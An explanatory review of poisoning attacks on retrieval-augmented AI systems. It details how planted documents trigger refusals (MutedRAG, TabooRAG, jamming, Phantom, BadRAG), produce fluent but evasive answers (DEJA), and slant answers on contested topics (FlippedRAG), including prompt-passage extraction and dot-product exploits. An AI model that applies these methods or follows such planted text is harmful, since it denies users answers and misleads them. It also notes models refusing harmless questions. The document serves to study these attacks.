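In Natural Questions, a planted document also competes with few correct passages. The benchmark's researchers found that for most of its questions, only one of the five passages retrieved from the clean corpus supported the correct answer. When they added five correct passages per question to the corpus, none of the three attack methods succeeded on more than 13% of questions in any dataset.

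### Blockers transferred poorly to other models

An attacker who cannot query the target system thousands of times might build a blocker on another system and hope it works on the target too. Shafran and colleagues tested this by changing only the generator. They counted only questions that both models had answered in the clean system. Blockers built by the search jammed 0% to 19% of these questions when transferred between the six open models, and 0% to 13% when transferred to eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

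These rates are hard to distinguish from no effect. A blocker displaces a genuine passage, and that alone reduced the small models' answers by up to 10%. The judge model also makes some errors. GPT-4o mini had the highest rates of the eight models, at 5% to 13%, but even those may be partly due to the lost passage.

The poor transfer could mean that large models resist blockers, or that a string tuned to one model does not work on another. To separate these explanations, Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly against three proprietary models. It jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The search can therefore work on large models, but ten questions per model are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and about 2% to 40% for one in ten.

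### Using the model's own safety refusals

Safety measures sometimes block harmless questions even when there is no attack. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off its filter for sexually explicit content. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) presents MutedRAG, an attack that deliberately provokes such refusals.

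A MutedRAG text contains a request that any safety-trained model should decline, such as one for help making a bomb. Suo and colleagues took these requests from the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. A harmful request among five passages would normally have little effect, since the generator would just answer the user. The attack therefore surrounds it with short phrases that present it as the new question. If the generator treats the harmful request as the question, it refuses, and the user who asked something innocent sees only the refusal.

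In the black-box version, each text targets a single question and opens with it. In the white-box version, one text can block answers to several questions. The attacker uses the retriever to group questions whose vectors are very similar, then picks a central question from each group as the opening and rewrites it to match the whole group while keeping it readable. For HotpotQA, 785 texts covered 4,232 questions, about five per text.

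Sharing texts across questions worked much better on some datasets than on others. The white-box texts reached the prompt for about 98% of the HotpotQA questions, but for 68% on Natural Questions and 43% on MS MARCO. The shared texts stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of the HotpotQA questions, as many as the black-box version did using a separate text for each question. On MS MARCO, they stopped it from answering 19%.

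Suo and colleagues tested the black-box version on eight models:

| Share of target questions refused | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 91% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 48% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 93% | 41% | 43% |
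| Vicuna-33B | 65% | 32% | 26% |

The clean system failed to answer 3,173 of the 7,405 HotpotQA questions, or 43%, compared with 13% on each of the other datasets. Suo and colleagues removed those questions, but a system that fails so often may also be easier to disrupt on the rest. HotpotQA questions draw on several articles, so the retrieved passages may supply only part of the answer, leaving less evidence to counter a planted text. Retrieval explains little of the difference in refusal rates between datasets. On Natural Questions, about 95% of the planted texts reached the prompt, yet GPT-4 refused only a quarter of the questions.

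The rates for individual models are also hard to interpret. Suo and colleagues used the same 4,232 HotpotQA questions for all eight models, so a more cautious model may have been unable to answer some of them even without the attack. They also count "I don't know" and "I cannot fulfill your request" as the same outcome, so the table doesn't show how many refusals came from safety training and how many from the model failing to follow the question.

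### Trigger words and false claims of privacy

Most of the documents described so far each block the answer to one known question. Phantom, an attack that Chaudhari and colleagues published in 2024, targets every question that contains a chosen trigger word, such as a company's name. Shafran and colleagues describe its documents as having three parts. The first gets the document retrieved when the trigger word appears in a question, the second is a string optimised to make a fixed response more likely, and the third is a direct instruction to give that response. The instruction was enough to make a system say that it doesn't know, even without the optimised string. The attacker has to know both the retriever and the generator in detail.

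BadRAG, which Xue and colleagues published the same year, also uses trigger words. Its denial-of-service attack plants a false claim that all the retrieved context is private. Developers train language models to protect personal information, so a generator that treats the passages as private may refuse to use any of them, including public ones. The attack needs enough planted documents to dominate the results. When Shafran and colleagues put the claim in a single document, it had no effect.

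The benchmark's researchers re-ran both attacks and found that the results depended on how the retriever computes similarity. On Natural Questions, BadRAG succeeded on 35% of questions under cosine similarity and 81% under the dot product. Phantom succeeded on 0% under cosine similarity, where its documents almost never reached the top five, and 97% under the dot product.

The dot product is easier to exploit than cosine similarity because it can be raised by lengthening a vector. For example, a question vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a passage vector of (0.7, 0.7) have a dot product of 0.98. If an attacker finds wording that doubles the passage's vector to (1.4, 1.4) without changing its direction, the dot product doubles to 1.96. Cosine similarity stays at 0.99 because it divides by length. An attacker who knows the retriever can search for text with an unusually long vector, and that text may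 outrank passages that match the question better.

Trigger words can also cause refusals on their own. The benchmark's researchers found that adding them to questions often made the system answer "I don't know" before anyone had planted a document. They had to choose a separate set of questions for these attacks to avoid counting those refusals as successful attacks.

### Refusal attacks on models from 2025 and 2026

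Developers have since replaced all the models that Shafran and colleagues and Suo and colleagues tested. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested refusal attacks on nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three from the Qwen family. They re-ran the earlier attacks and added one of their own, TabooRAG.

TabooRAG plants documents that place something from the question in an invented situation where answering looks risky. If a question asks the system to identify someone, for example, the planted document may be a fictitious court order protecting that person's identity. These documents contain no gibberish or commands, but the apparent risk gives the generator a reason to refuse. Li and colleagues use three types of risk: physical harm, prejudice against social groups, and breaches of law or policy.

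The attacker builds the document in a mock-up, without contacting the target system. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, writes four competing passages, two that answer the question and two that are only on topic. It then drafts the planted document in the style of an encyclopaedia or a legal text. A stand-in retriever checks that no more than two of the competing passages rank above the draft. A stand-in generator, DeepSeek-V3.2, responds to the question, and a judge model decides whether the response is a refusal. If the attempt fails, GPT-5.2 is told what went wrong and tries again.

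The attacker stores successful approaches in a library and draws on them for similar questions. The library cut the average number of drafts from 18.8 to 7.3 and raised the success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions from 46% to 76%. Li and colleagues counted nine model calls per TabooRAG document, compared with 3,913 for Shafran and colleagues' search method.

They sampled 200 questions from each dataset and left out those the clean system could not answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. In each cell, the first figure is the share of planted documents that reached the top five, and the second is the share of questions refused.

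| Attack on GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to seek refusals (five texts) | 89% / 42.8% | 69% / 29.4% | 100% / 43.1% |
| Black-box search | 96% / 21.5% | 90% / 19.5% | 98% / 25.2% |
| MutedRAG | 94% / 5.6% | 82% / 2.0% | 100% / 4.6% |
| WDoS | 36% / 25.0% | 16% / 8.5% | 100% / 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | 82% / 76.3% | 71% / 68.5% | 100% / 94.5% |

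MutedRAG has almost stopped working on GPT-5.2. Its texts still reach the prompt, but the model ignores the change of subject and answers the user. Of the nine models, only the old Llama-3-8B remained highly vulnerable, refusing 68% to 75% of questions. The other eight never refused more than 23%. The search method remained somewhat more effective, but on Natural Questions it too succeeded much less often against GPT-5.2 than against Llama-3-8B (64%).

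New models can still obey a planted instruction that looks relevant to the question, even where MutedRAG's abrupt change of subject fails. WDoS, an attack from an earlier benchmark called SafeRAG, wraps an instruction to refuse in a warning about the question's topic. Its refusal rates were low on two of the datasets, largely because the planted document was often not retrieved. Assuming every refusal came from a question where the document reached the prompt, GPT-5.2 refused about 69% of those questions on Natural Questions and 52% on MS MARCO.

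TabooRAG's success ranged from 46% to 94.5% across the nine models and three datasets. Unlike the gibberish blockers, its documents also worked well on models they weren't built against. Li and colleagues built a set of documents against each of the nine models and tried every set on all nine. On Natural Questions, success ranged from 42% to 91%, and documents built against Llama-3-8B made GPT-5.2 refuse 83% of questions. Better retrieval didn't necessarily keep the documents out. When Li and colleagues added a modern reranker, 98% of the documents reached GPT-5.2, and the refusal rate rose from 76% to 90%.

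Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call alignment homogeneity, meaning that developers train their models to refuse in similar situations, so a risk that makes one model refuse tends to make others refuse too. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A plausible document may affect many models because they all process it in a similar way, as they do with PoisonedRAG's false facts. The adapted PoisonedRAG attack offers some support for alignment homogeneity, since even with five texts it produced far fewer refusals than one TabooRAG document.

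These results come from one study, whose default version used GPT-5.2 both to write the documents and to judge the answers. When five weaker models wrote the documents instead, starting with an empty library, they were less effective, making GPT-5.2 refuse between 42% and 66% of the Natural Questions set. The order in which the attacker worked through the questions changed a target's refusal rate by up to 12 points. Li and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.2.

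### Are safer models easier to jam?

Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores tend to be more vulnerable to jamming. They attribute this to training that makes a model reluctant to produce harmful text, because an attacker can exploit that reluctance.

Shafran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models' resistance to jamming with their scores on DecodingTrust, a set of tests for toxicity, privacy, robustness and other qualities. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and the least toxic output, but it was the easiest to jam. Vicuna-7B and a Mistral variant had similar toxicity scores and similar resistance to jamming, though the variant was not the Mistral model the researchers had attacked. With only three models, the top-ranked one would be the easiest to jam a third of the time by chance. The researchers also compared their results with three other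 safety benchmarks and found no consistent relationship.

The jamming results only partly support the explanation. On Llama-2-7B, the search did better by 7 to 12 points when its target was a safety refusal rather than a reply citing a lack of information, in three of the four combinations of dataset and retriever. For Llama-2-13B, the target made little difference. Llama-2-7B also lost more than a fifth of its answers to a document made of the question and a row of exclamation marks. That document contains nothing unsafe, so the result looks more like a tendency not to answer when the text is odd.

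Shafran and colleagues also suggest that stronger safety training could explain why the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was easier to jam than the 70-billion version. The jamming rates were 2% to 7% for the larger model and 0% to 5% for the smaller one, and errors by the judge model could account for a difference that small.

MutedRAG should be a better test because it is designed to trigger safety refusals. Yet GPT-4 had the lowest refusal rates of the eight models on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Suo and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 stayed focused on the user's question. Vicuna-7B, which ranks below Llama 2 on one of the safety benchmarks that Shafran and colleagues consulted, still refused 95% of the HotpotQA questions. In the poisoning benchmark's comparison of ten models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted poisoning markedly better than the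 others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer.

The newer results suggest that a model's vulnerability depends heavily on the attack. Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 was the least affected by MutedRAG on every dataset, but the most affected by TabooRAG on MS MARCO and HotpotQA and the second most affected on Natural Questions. GPT-5.2 can evidently recognise a harmful request unrelated to the user's question, but it cannot reliably tell an invented legal restriction from a real one. It is still unclear whether safety training causes that weakness, because these studies compare models that also differ in size, age and reading ability. Attacking the same model before and after its safety training would test this directly.

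## How can a system be made to answer fluently and say nothing?

A soft failure, unlike a refusal, does not alert the reader that something has gone wrong. In the "Hotel California" example from Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned system discusses the song fluently but does not settle on an answer, citing invented disagreements.

A reader could easily blame the sources for such an evasive answer, because real collections contain gaps and contradictions and the reader never sees the answer the system would have given without the poisoning. An operator who searches the logs for refusals would also miss it.

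### Building the evasive document

Zhang and colleagues call their method DEJA, short for Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack. The attacker plants one document per question and sees only the system's responses. A helper model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the document. It begins by choosing whichever of six excuses best suits the question:

- sources disagree;
- the matter is one of interpretation;
- a rule or embargo limits what anyone can say;
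- the answer depends on hidden factors;
- the records are incomplete or out of date;
- the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

The document opens with the target question. The second part, the retrieval hook, is full of words related to the subject so that the retriever ranks the document highly. The hook also introduces the chosen excuse, which leads into the evasive content in the last part, the payload.

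The hook for the question about where *The Great Outdoors* takes place described forests and lakeside resorts, then mentioned discrepancies in the archives. The payload cited conflicting records supposedly found by an invented standards body and recommended that answers present several accounts. The system then gave an answer that did so.

### Why the search aims for a middling score

DEJA improves the payload through an evolutionary search of at most ten rounds. It starts with a small set of drafts, tries them on the system and grades each response with the Answer Utility Score, which rates usefulness from 1 to 5. The next round builds on the three best drafts. The helper model edits them lightly, combines two of them, tries a new angle, or corrects a draft after a judge model has diagnosed why it failed.

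The lowest score might seem the natural target, but the bottom of the scale is an outright refusal, so a search for the lowest score would select documents that cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues aim for 3.0 instead, inside the soft-failure range of 2.0 to 3.5. For a response with score u, the search calculates

distance = w × |u − 3.0|, where w is 1.5 if u is above 3.5 and 1 otherwise,

and keeps the drafts with the smallest distances. A useful answer that scores 4.0 has a distance of 1.5, an evasive one at 2.5 has a distance of 0.5, and a refusal at 1.0 has a distance of 2.0. The search stops once a response comes within 0.1 of the target. Aiming for 3.0 also leaves some room on both sides, since the same document can produce a slightly better or worse answer on another run.

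Pushing a model too hard towards evasion can easily make it refuse. Zhang and colleagues also tested a planted instruction for the generator to acknowledge the question, stress controversy and withhold any firm answer. With it, 79% of Llama-2-7B's responses on HotpotQA were hard failures.

The search took three to five rounds on average against Llama-2-7B, or roughly two to three minutes per document. Each round tested five to ten drafts, so an attacker needs dozens of queries, compared with more than 5,000 for the word-by-word search that Shafran and colleagues used.

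### How often the answers became evasive

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the financial questions in FiQA. Their main targets were Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2. For comparison, they adapted three earlier attacks to aim for soft failures too: the planted instruction, PoisonedRAG and jamming. Their version of PoisonedRAG combined the question with a single evasive text from a language model. Their version of jamming started with such a text and refined it with Shafran and colleagues' search.

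The table shows results with the GTR-base retriever, averaged over three runs. Each cell lists the soft-failure rate, then the hard-failure rate.

| Dataset and generator | Planted instruction | Jamming | PoisonedRAG | DEJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 42% / 30% | 39% / 33% | 65% / 6% | 92% / 1% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-13B | 39% / 34% | 39% / 13% | 37% / 8% | 88% / 2% |
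| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 71% / 3% | 34% / 5% | 40% / 1% | 82% / 0% |
| FiQA, Llama-2-7B | 68% / 23% | 76% / 14% | 81% / 5% | 98% / 0% |
| FiQA, Llama-2-13B | 79% / 12% | 77% / 9% | 84% / 1% | 98% / 0% |
| FiQA, Mistral-7B | 89% / 2% | 68% / 5% | 69% / 0% | 94% / 0% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B | 16% / 79% | 27% / 38% | 29% / 39% | 80% / 14% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | 26% / 71% | 27% / 51% | 27% / 51% | 82% / 14% |
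| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 73% / 26% | 26% / 42% | 35% / 14% | 82% / 4% |

DEJA produced soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions and hard failures on less than 15%. With Contriever, the other retriever, the soft-failure rates were 85% to 98%.

The comparison with jamming looks unfair, though. Zhang and colleagues say they excluded questions that the clean system answered poorly, but the jamming percentages all fit a full set of 100 questions. On Natural Questions and FiQA, the number of hard failures under jamming is within four of the number of excluded questions for every combination of generator and retriever, and identical for three of the FiQA combinations. Most of those "refusals" may therefore be questions that the system already failed before the attack. For Llama-2-7B with GTR-base on Natural Questions, if all 31 excluded questions are among the 33 hard failures, jamming's soft-failure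 rate on the other 69 was about 57%, not 39%, which is still well below DEJA's 92%.

### How much of this is ordinary vagueness?

On FiQA, every rival attack scored about 68% or higher. With Contriever and Mistral-7B, the planted instruction beat DEJA by 98% to 96%. Financial questions often leave out details about the person asking, so a generator may need little manipulation to fill its answer with caveats. FiQA therefore seems a poor test of whether DEJA's elaborate method is necessary. The rivals' high scores don't prove that the measure is faulty, since Zhang and colleagues had adapted those attacks to produce evasive answers.

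The experiment lacks a control with a harmless extra document, such as an irrelevant or merely wordy one, which would show how much any additional text lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions whose clean answers had scored at least 4.0, and some of those answers would probably score lower on a second run, even without an attack. Repeating the clean run would show how many.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop. On FiQA with GTR-base, the scores of DEJA's responses differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.17 to 0.24 points, so their mean was at most 3.24. That is at least three-quarters of a point below the lowest clean score that Zhang and colleagues accepted.

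Hedging is also fairly uncommon in ordinary answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that, with no attacker, models hedged 11.1% of their correct answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. When questions left out necessary context, as financial questions often do, models hedged 16.4% of their correct answers. These rates are far below DEJA's, though they aren't a direct baseline for soft failure because a hedged answer can be useful.

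The judge might still be marking down complete answers for cautious wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. With the added phrases, Llama-3-8B accepted 48% of GPT-4's correct answers, down from 95%. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 92%, also down from 95%, and human judges based their decisions on correctness. Llama-3-70B labelled 84% of DEJA's responses on Natural Questions as soft failures, so cautious phrasing alone probably doesn't account for most of them. However, the two studies gave their judges different tasks, and only the earlier one supplied a reference answer.

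### Which parts of DEJA matter

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of DEJA one at a time and repeated the attack on HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B. The cells again give soft-failure and hard-failure rates.

| Version of DEJA | GTR-base | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81% / 13% | 85% / 11% |
| No choice of strategy | 68% / 8% | 76% / 13% |
| No retrieval hook | 71% / 24% | 71% / 25% |
| No correction from the judge's feedback | 79% / 10% | 78% / 20% |
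| No evolutionary search | 73% / 12% | 74% / 16% |

The hook has the clearest effect. Removing it roughly doubled hard failures with both retrievers. Zhang and colleagues think that without the hook, the sudden move from the question to evasive text makes the generator distrust the document or refuse.

The other effects are less certain because the test with GTR-base used only 78 questions. Removing the feedback step reduced soft failures by one and also reduced hard failures with GTR-base, but it increased hard failures with Contriever, so the step's role is unclear. The evolutionary search added six soft failures with GTR-base and ten with Contriever.

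An attacker could therefore skip the search and still succeed on nearly three-quarters of these questions. The adapted PoisonedRAG attack, which had neither a hook nor a search, succeeded on 29% with GTR-base and 23% with Contriever. Either the hook or the search alone seems to provide most of the benefit, and using both adds a smaller gain. This comparison is rough because the evasive texts in the two attacks may differ in other ways.

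Zhang and colleagues also removed the target question from the start of the document. The share of documents that reached the prompt fell from 99% to 71%, but the soft-failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%. The soft-failure rate is then higher than the retrieval rate, possibly because some answers were vague even without the planted document in the prompt. Another possible reason is that the retrieval figure covers all 100 questions and the soft-failure figure only the 78 left after exclusions.

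### Transfer to other models

The main target models date from 2023. In smaller tests, Zhang and colleagues built documents to attack one model and used them unchanged on others, including three proprietary models.

| Soft-failure rate on the target | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document built on Llama-2-7B | 67% | 71% | 47% |
| Document built on the target itself | 76% | 94% | 58% |

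These rates are much higher than those for Shafran and colleagues' gibberish blockers, which jammed at most 13% of questions when transferred to larger or proprietary models. DEJA's documents are ordinary prose, so their effect depends less on which model they were built against. Documents built against Claude 3.5 Haiku caused soft failures on 69% to 87% of questions for the other five models but only 58% for Claude, which seems to have resisted the content itself. Zhang and colleagues don't report hard failures for these tests, so the remaining responses could be useful answers or refusals.

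They also ran DEJA directly against three newer open models. Llama-3-8B was about as vulnerable as its predecessors, with soft-failure rates of 79% to 100%. Two small Qwen models were less vulnerable, with rates of 53% and 54% on Natural Questions and 41% and 44% on HotpotQA, but both rates exceeded 75% on FiQA. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on the original targets or on the several generations of more capable models released since.

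### Do conflicting sources make models hedge?

Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failures to safety training, which teaches models to be cautious when evidence is uncertain. If so, they should hedge a lot when sources contradict each other, but several studies found that models often ignore the contradiction.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B web passages that disagreed on 100 contested questions. On average, at least half the claims in a response were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Prompts that asked for balance made little difference. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, told a very small Qwen model to describe any disagreement between two documents, and it did so in only 35.3% of cases. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given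 about 1,000 words of text almost always gave one answer without mentioning the alternative. The prompt had asked for just a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers dropped that request.

In the *Great Outdoors* example, DEJA's document states that the records conflict and recommends how an answer should deal with this. The generator therefore doesn't have to detect a contradiction itself, only to accept the claim or follow the recommendation. The attack may work much as PoisonedRAG does, but with a false claim about the state of the evidence instead of a false fact. Planting contradictory facts without comment would help distinguish this explanation from a general tendency to hedge, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

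*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for a link with training. It found that signs of uncertainty in a prompt can make models decline problems they are able to solve. This behaviour emerged through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and larger models could be less prone to it. However, the study covered abstention, which is closer to a hard failure than to a long, evasive answer.

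### Other ways to degrade a service without a refusal

An earlier benchmark, *SafeRAG* (2025), includes an attack called silver noise that contains no false claims. The researchers take one relevant fact from the genuine passages, have a language model restate it in different ways, and add eight of these versions to the passages. This repetition could crowd out other facts that a full answer needs.

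Zhang and colleagues tested only question answering, but they suggest that invented conflicts could also spoil summaries or answers drawn from structured data. Attackers can also slow down agents, which carry out tasks by using tools and reading outside material, without changing their answers. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that leads an agent to a resource containing long mathematical or logical problems. The agent works on these problems and takes more than ten times as long to finish its original task, but still completes it correctly.

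## How do planted documents change the side an answer takes?

An attacker can slant an answer on a contested question by raising existing documents from one side in the search ranking until they take up most of the prompt. The language model then has a one-sided selection to summarise.

Chen and colleagues give the example of whether schools should use corporal punishment. Before the attack, their system strongly opposed it. After they raised the ranking of documents in favour, without changing the generator or its instructions, the system supported it.

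Their attack, FlippedRAG, has a simple goal. For a set Q of contested questions and a target stance t, the attacker alters a few documents so as to maximise

(1/|Q|) × Σ 1[stance(G(q, D(q))) = t],

where the sum runs over every question q in Q, D(q) is the set of documents that the retriever passes on for q, and G is the generator. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the answer takes the target stance and 0 if it doesn't. The whole expression is the share of questions on which the answer takes the attacker's side.

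An attacker can't directly maximise the effect on the answer, because they can't see inside the system to work out how a small change of wording would move it. FlippedRAG therefore targets the ranking of documents, which an attacker can learn to predict, and relies on the generator to follow the sources it is given.

### Imitating the hidden retriever

In the first stage of the attack, the attacker asks the system ordinary questions and adds a request to copy out the passages in its prompt. Chen and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT in March 2025, with web search switched on, and it reproduced text that exactly matched the web pages it cited. They ran all their manipulation experiments on a system they had built themselves, not on ChatGPT.

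The copied passages show what the retriever ranks highly. The attacker pairs each one with passages that the retriever presumably ranked lower, some from further down the same copied list and some from elsewhere in the collection. The attacker then trains a small public ranking model to score each copied passage above the passages paired with it. After enough examples, the model can stand in for the hidden retriever, and the attacker can inspect it freely.

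The training questions came from MS MARCO rather than the contested topics, so an operator watching for unusual interest in abortion or taxation would probably see none. The data set has only about 500 questions, roughly a tenth of what Shafran and colleagues' search needed for a single blocker.

Chen and colleagues built stand-ins to imitate four retrievers. For a given question, 57% to 63% of a stand-in's top ten passages were also in the real retriever's top ten.

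### Raising the chosen documents

In the second stage, the attacker picks documents that already argue for the target side and adds about 15 tokens, roughly a short sentence, to the start of each. The rest of each document is unchanged.

The attacker writes the added text using an existing method called Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger (PAT). Because the attacker runs the stand-in, they can calculate how each possible word would change its score. PAT builds the text one word at a time and keeps the 30 most promising versions at each step. Versions score higher if they are relevant to the question, with the current top-ranked document as a benchmark. They also score higher if they read fluently and lead naturally into the document that follows, so that the addition doesn't look like gibberish.

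Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 30 topics from ProCon.org, which sets out arguments for and against public policies. They mixed about 30 passages per topic with passages from MS MARCO to make a corpus of about 500,000 documents. They altered 3 to 10 documents per topic, and the retriever passed three documents to the generator.

The table's first results column shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target side's share of the top three documents. The other columns show the share of topics on which the answer moved towards the target side. Each cell lists the result for a "pro" target and then for a "con" target.

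| Retriever | Gain in top three (points) | Llama-3-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 37 / 37 | 53% / 53% | 47% / 47% | 37% / 47% |
| ANCE | 38 / 33 | 53% / 37% | 57% / 40% | 47% / 47% |
| coCondenser | 27 / 17 | 43% / 33% | 37% / 37% | 37% / 33% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 11 / 16 | 30% / 40% | 33% / 40% | 30% / 37% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the results as a 40% to 50% chance of success and an average shift in stance of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 (con) to 2 (pro). The averages across all 24 combinations are slightly lower, at 41% and 0.43. The successes include answers that moved only as far as neutral and probably a few that would have moved without an attack.

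Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest of the four retrievers, ranked among the top three on a public leaderboard when Chen and colleagues tested it. The attack worked less well against it than against Contriever, with an average success rate of 35% rather than 47% and an average move of 0.30 rather than 0.57. The added text raised 55% to 58% of the altered documents in Qwen3's rankings, compared with 74% to 78% in Contriever's. Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the stand-in matched Qwen3 about as well as it matched the other retrievers.

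The choice of generator made less difference. The average success rates for Llama-3, Mixtral and Vicuna were within four percentage points of one another, or about one topic in 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 and Mixtral changed sides more often than Vicuna because they follow instructions better. All three models are small or old by now, and none of these experiments targeted a leading commercial model.

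Some answers moved away from the attacker's side. With Qwen3, Vicuna and a "con" target, for instance, the attack succeeded on 11 of 30 topics, moving those answers at least 11 steps towards con in total. But the average move across all 30 topics was 0.23, a net gain of only seven steps, so other answers must have moved at least four steps the other way. Chen and colleagues think random variation in the generator accounts for some of these reversals, and their repeated clean runs show that it can cause them.

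### How much depends on filling the prompt

The attacker altered at least three documents per topic and the retriever passed three to the generator, so altered documents could fill the whole prompt. When they did, the prompt presented only one side, and the answer was not the result of comparing two. The generator's instructions, a standard template from the software library LangChain, also required it to answer from the retrieved text.

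Chen and colleagues varied the number of altered documents from one to ten. Success rose throughout, but more slowly after three, the most the prompt could hold. With Contriever, the attack raised the target side's share of the documents in the prompt by 37 percentage points, or about one more document out of three. If the clean prompts were evenly split, the target side would have gone from 1.5 documents to 2.6 on average. It is therefore hard to tell how often one slanted document would sway a generator that also had two good opposing ones.

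A system that retrieved ten or twenty documents would be harder to fill with planted documents, and one that searched the open web might be too. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents, the attack's effect fell slightly and then levelled off. But most of the documents they added, which came from MS MARCO, have nothing to do with the contested topics. On the web, an attacker's pages would compete with many more pages about abortion or corporate tax than the 30 or so passages per topic in this test.

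With Llama-3, PAT had an average success rate of 31% when it used the unmodified public ranking model and sent no queries to the target system. Training that model to imitate the retriever raised the average to 43%.

Chen and colleagues also compared FlippedRAG with other attacks, using Contriever and Llama-3:

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Success, pro / con |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | New one-sided text that opens with the question | 57% / 67% |
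| FlippedRAG | Short optimised text on existing documents | 63% / 53% |
| Disinformation with static text | New one-sided text, and a note on opposing documents that experts dispute them | 47% / 43% |
| PAT without imitation | Short text optimised on a public ranking model | 43% / 40% |
| Disinformation | New one-sided text | 40% / 37% |
| Static text | The note on opposing documents | 40% / 27% |
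| Prompt injection | An instruction to take the target side | 27% / 50% |
| GARAG | Changes from a search method designed to cause factual errors | 10% / 13% |

PoisonedRAG did about as well as FlippedRAG, and its average shift was larger for both targets. It also needs no queries or stand-in. Chen and colleagues defend the more elaborate FlippedRAG mainly by arguing that PoisonedRAG's copied questions and machine-written text are easier to detect.

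The static text attack moved 40% of answers in the "pro" test with a single sentence casting doubt on the opposing documents, without promoting anything. However, the attacker needs permission to edit other people's documents, which they might have on a wiki but not on a review site or a newspaper's website.

### Are some subjects harder to manipulate?

An earlier version of the attack seemed to work poorly on political topics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, imitated one retriever, coCondenser, and altered every document on the target side. They used the same scale from 0 to 2 and divided the topics into four themes.

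| Theme | Altered documents that rose | Target side's share of top three, before and after | Average move, Qwen1.5-14B | Average move, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 17% | 48% → 57% | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Education | 33% | 28% → 39% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Society | 50% | 39% → 56% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Health | 50% | 33% → 44% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On government topics, Qwen's answers moved slightly against the attacker. Chen and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that developers may have trained the generators on government-related material, which helped them resist slanted sources, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the generator had less slanted material to resist, because the attack raised only 17% of the altered government documents in retrieval. The sample may also be small. All the average moves are consistent with just 12 tests per theme, in which case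 Qwen's average of −0.17 on government topics is a net change of two steps.

In the later FlippedRAG experiments, by contrast, government was the theme with the largest effect overall. For a "pro" target, 54% to 62% of answers on government topics moved towards the attacker's side, compared with 17% to 33% on society topics. Chen and colleagues now attribute the differences to the retriever, whose rankings were easier to distort for government and education. That can't be the full explanation, because the attack distorted the education rankings just as much for both targets but was much less successful when the target was "con". Judging by the percentages, each theme had between 6 and 13 topics, so one or two answers could change the order of the themes.

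### Slanting a whole topic

FlippedRAG prepares its documents for one question per topic, but someone forming an opinion may ask several. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a set of related questions. On whether binge-watching is good for you, the set included whether it is addictive or relaxing and what people think of the trend.

A planted document meant to rank well for many questions can't match each one as closely as a document aimed at that question alone. To take an exaggerated case, suppose two questions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A document at (1, 0) scores 1 on one question and 0 on the other, while a document at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.7 on both. The second document outranks the best genuine documents on both questions if they score 0.6, but on neither if they score 0.8. An attack on a whole topic therefore works best when the questions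 are similar and the genuine documents don't match them closely.

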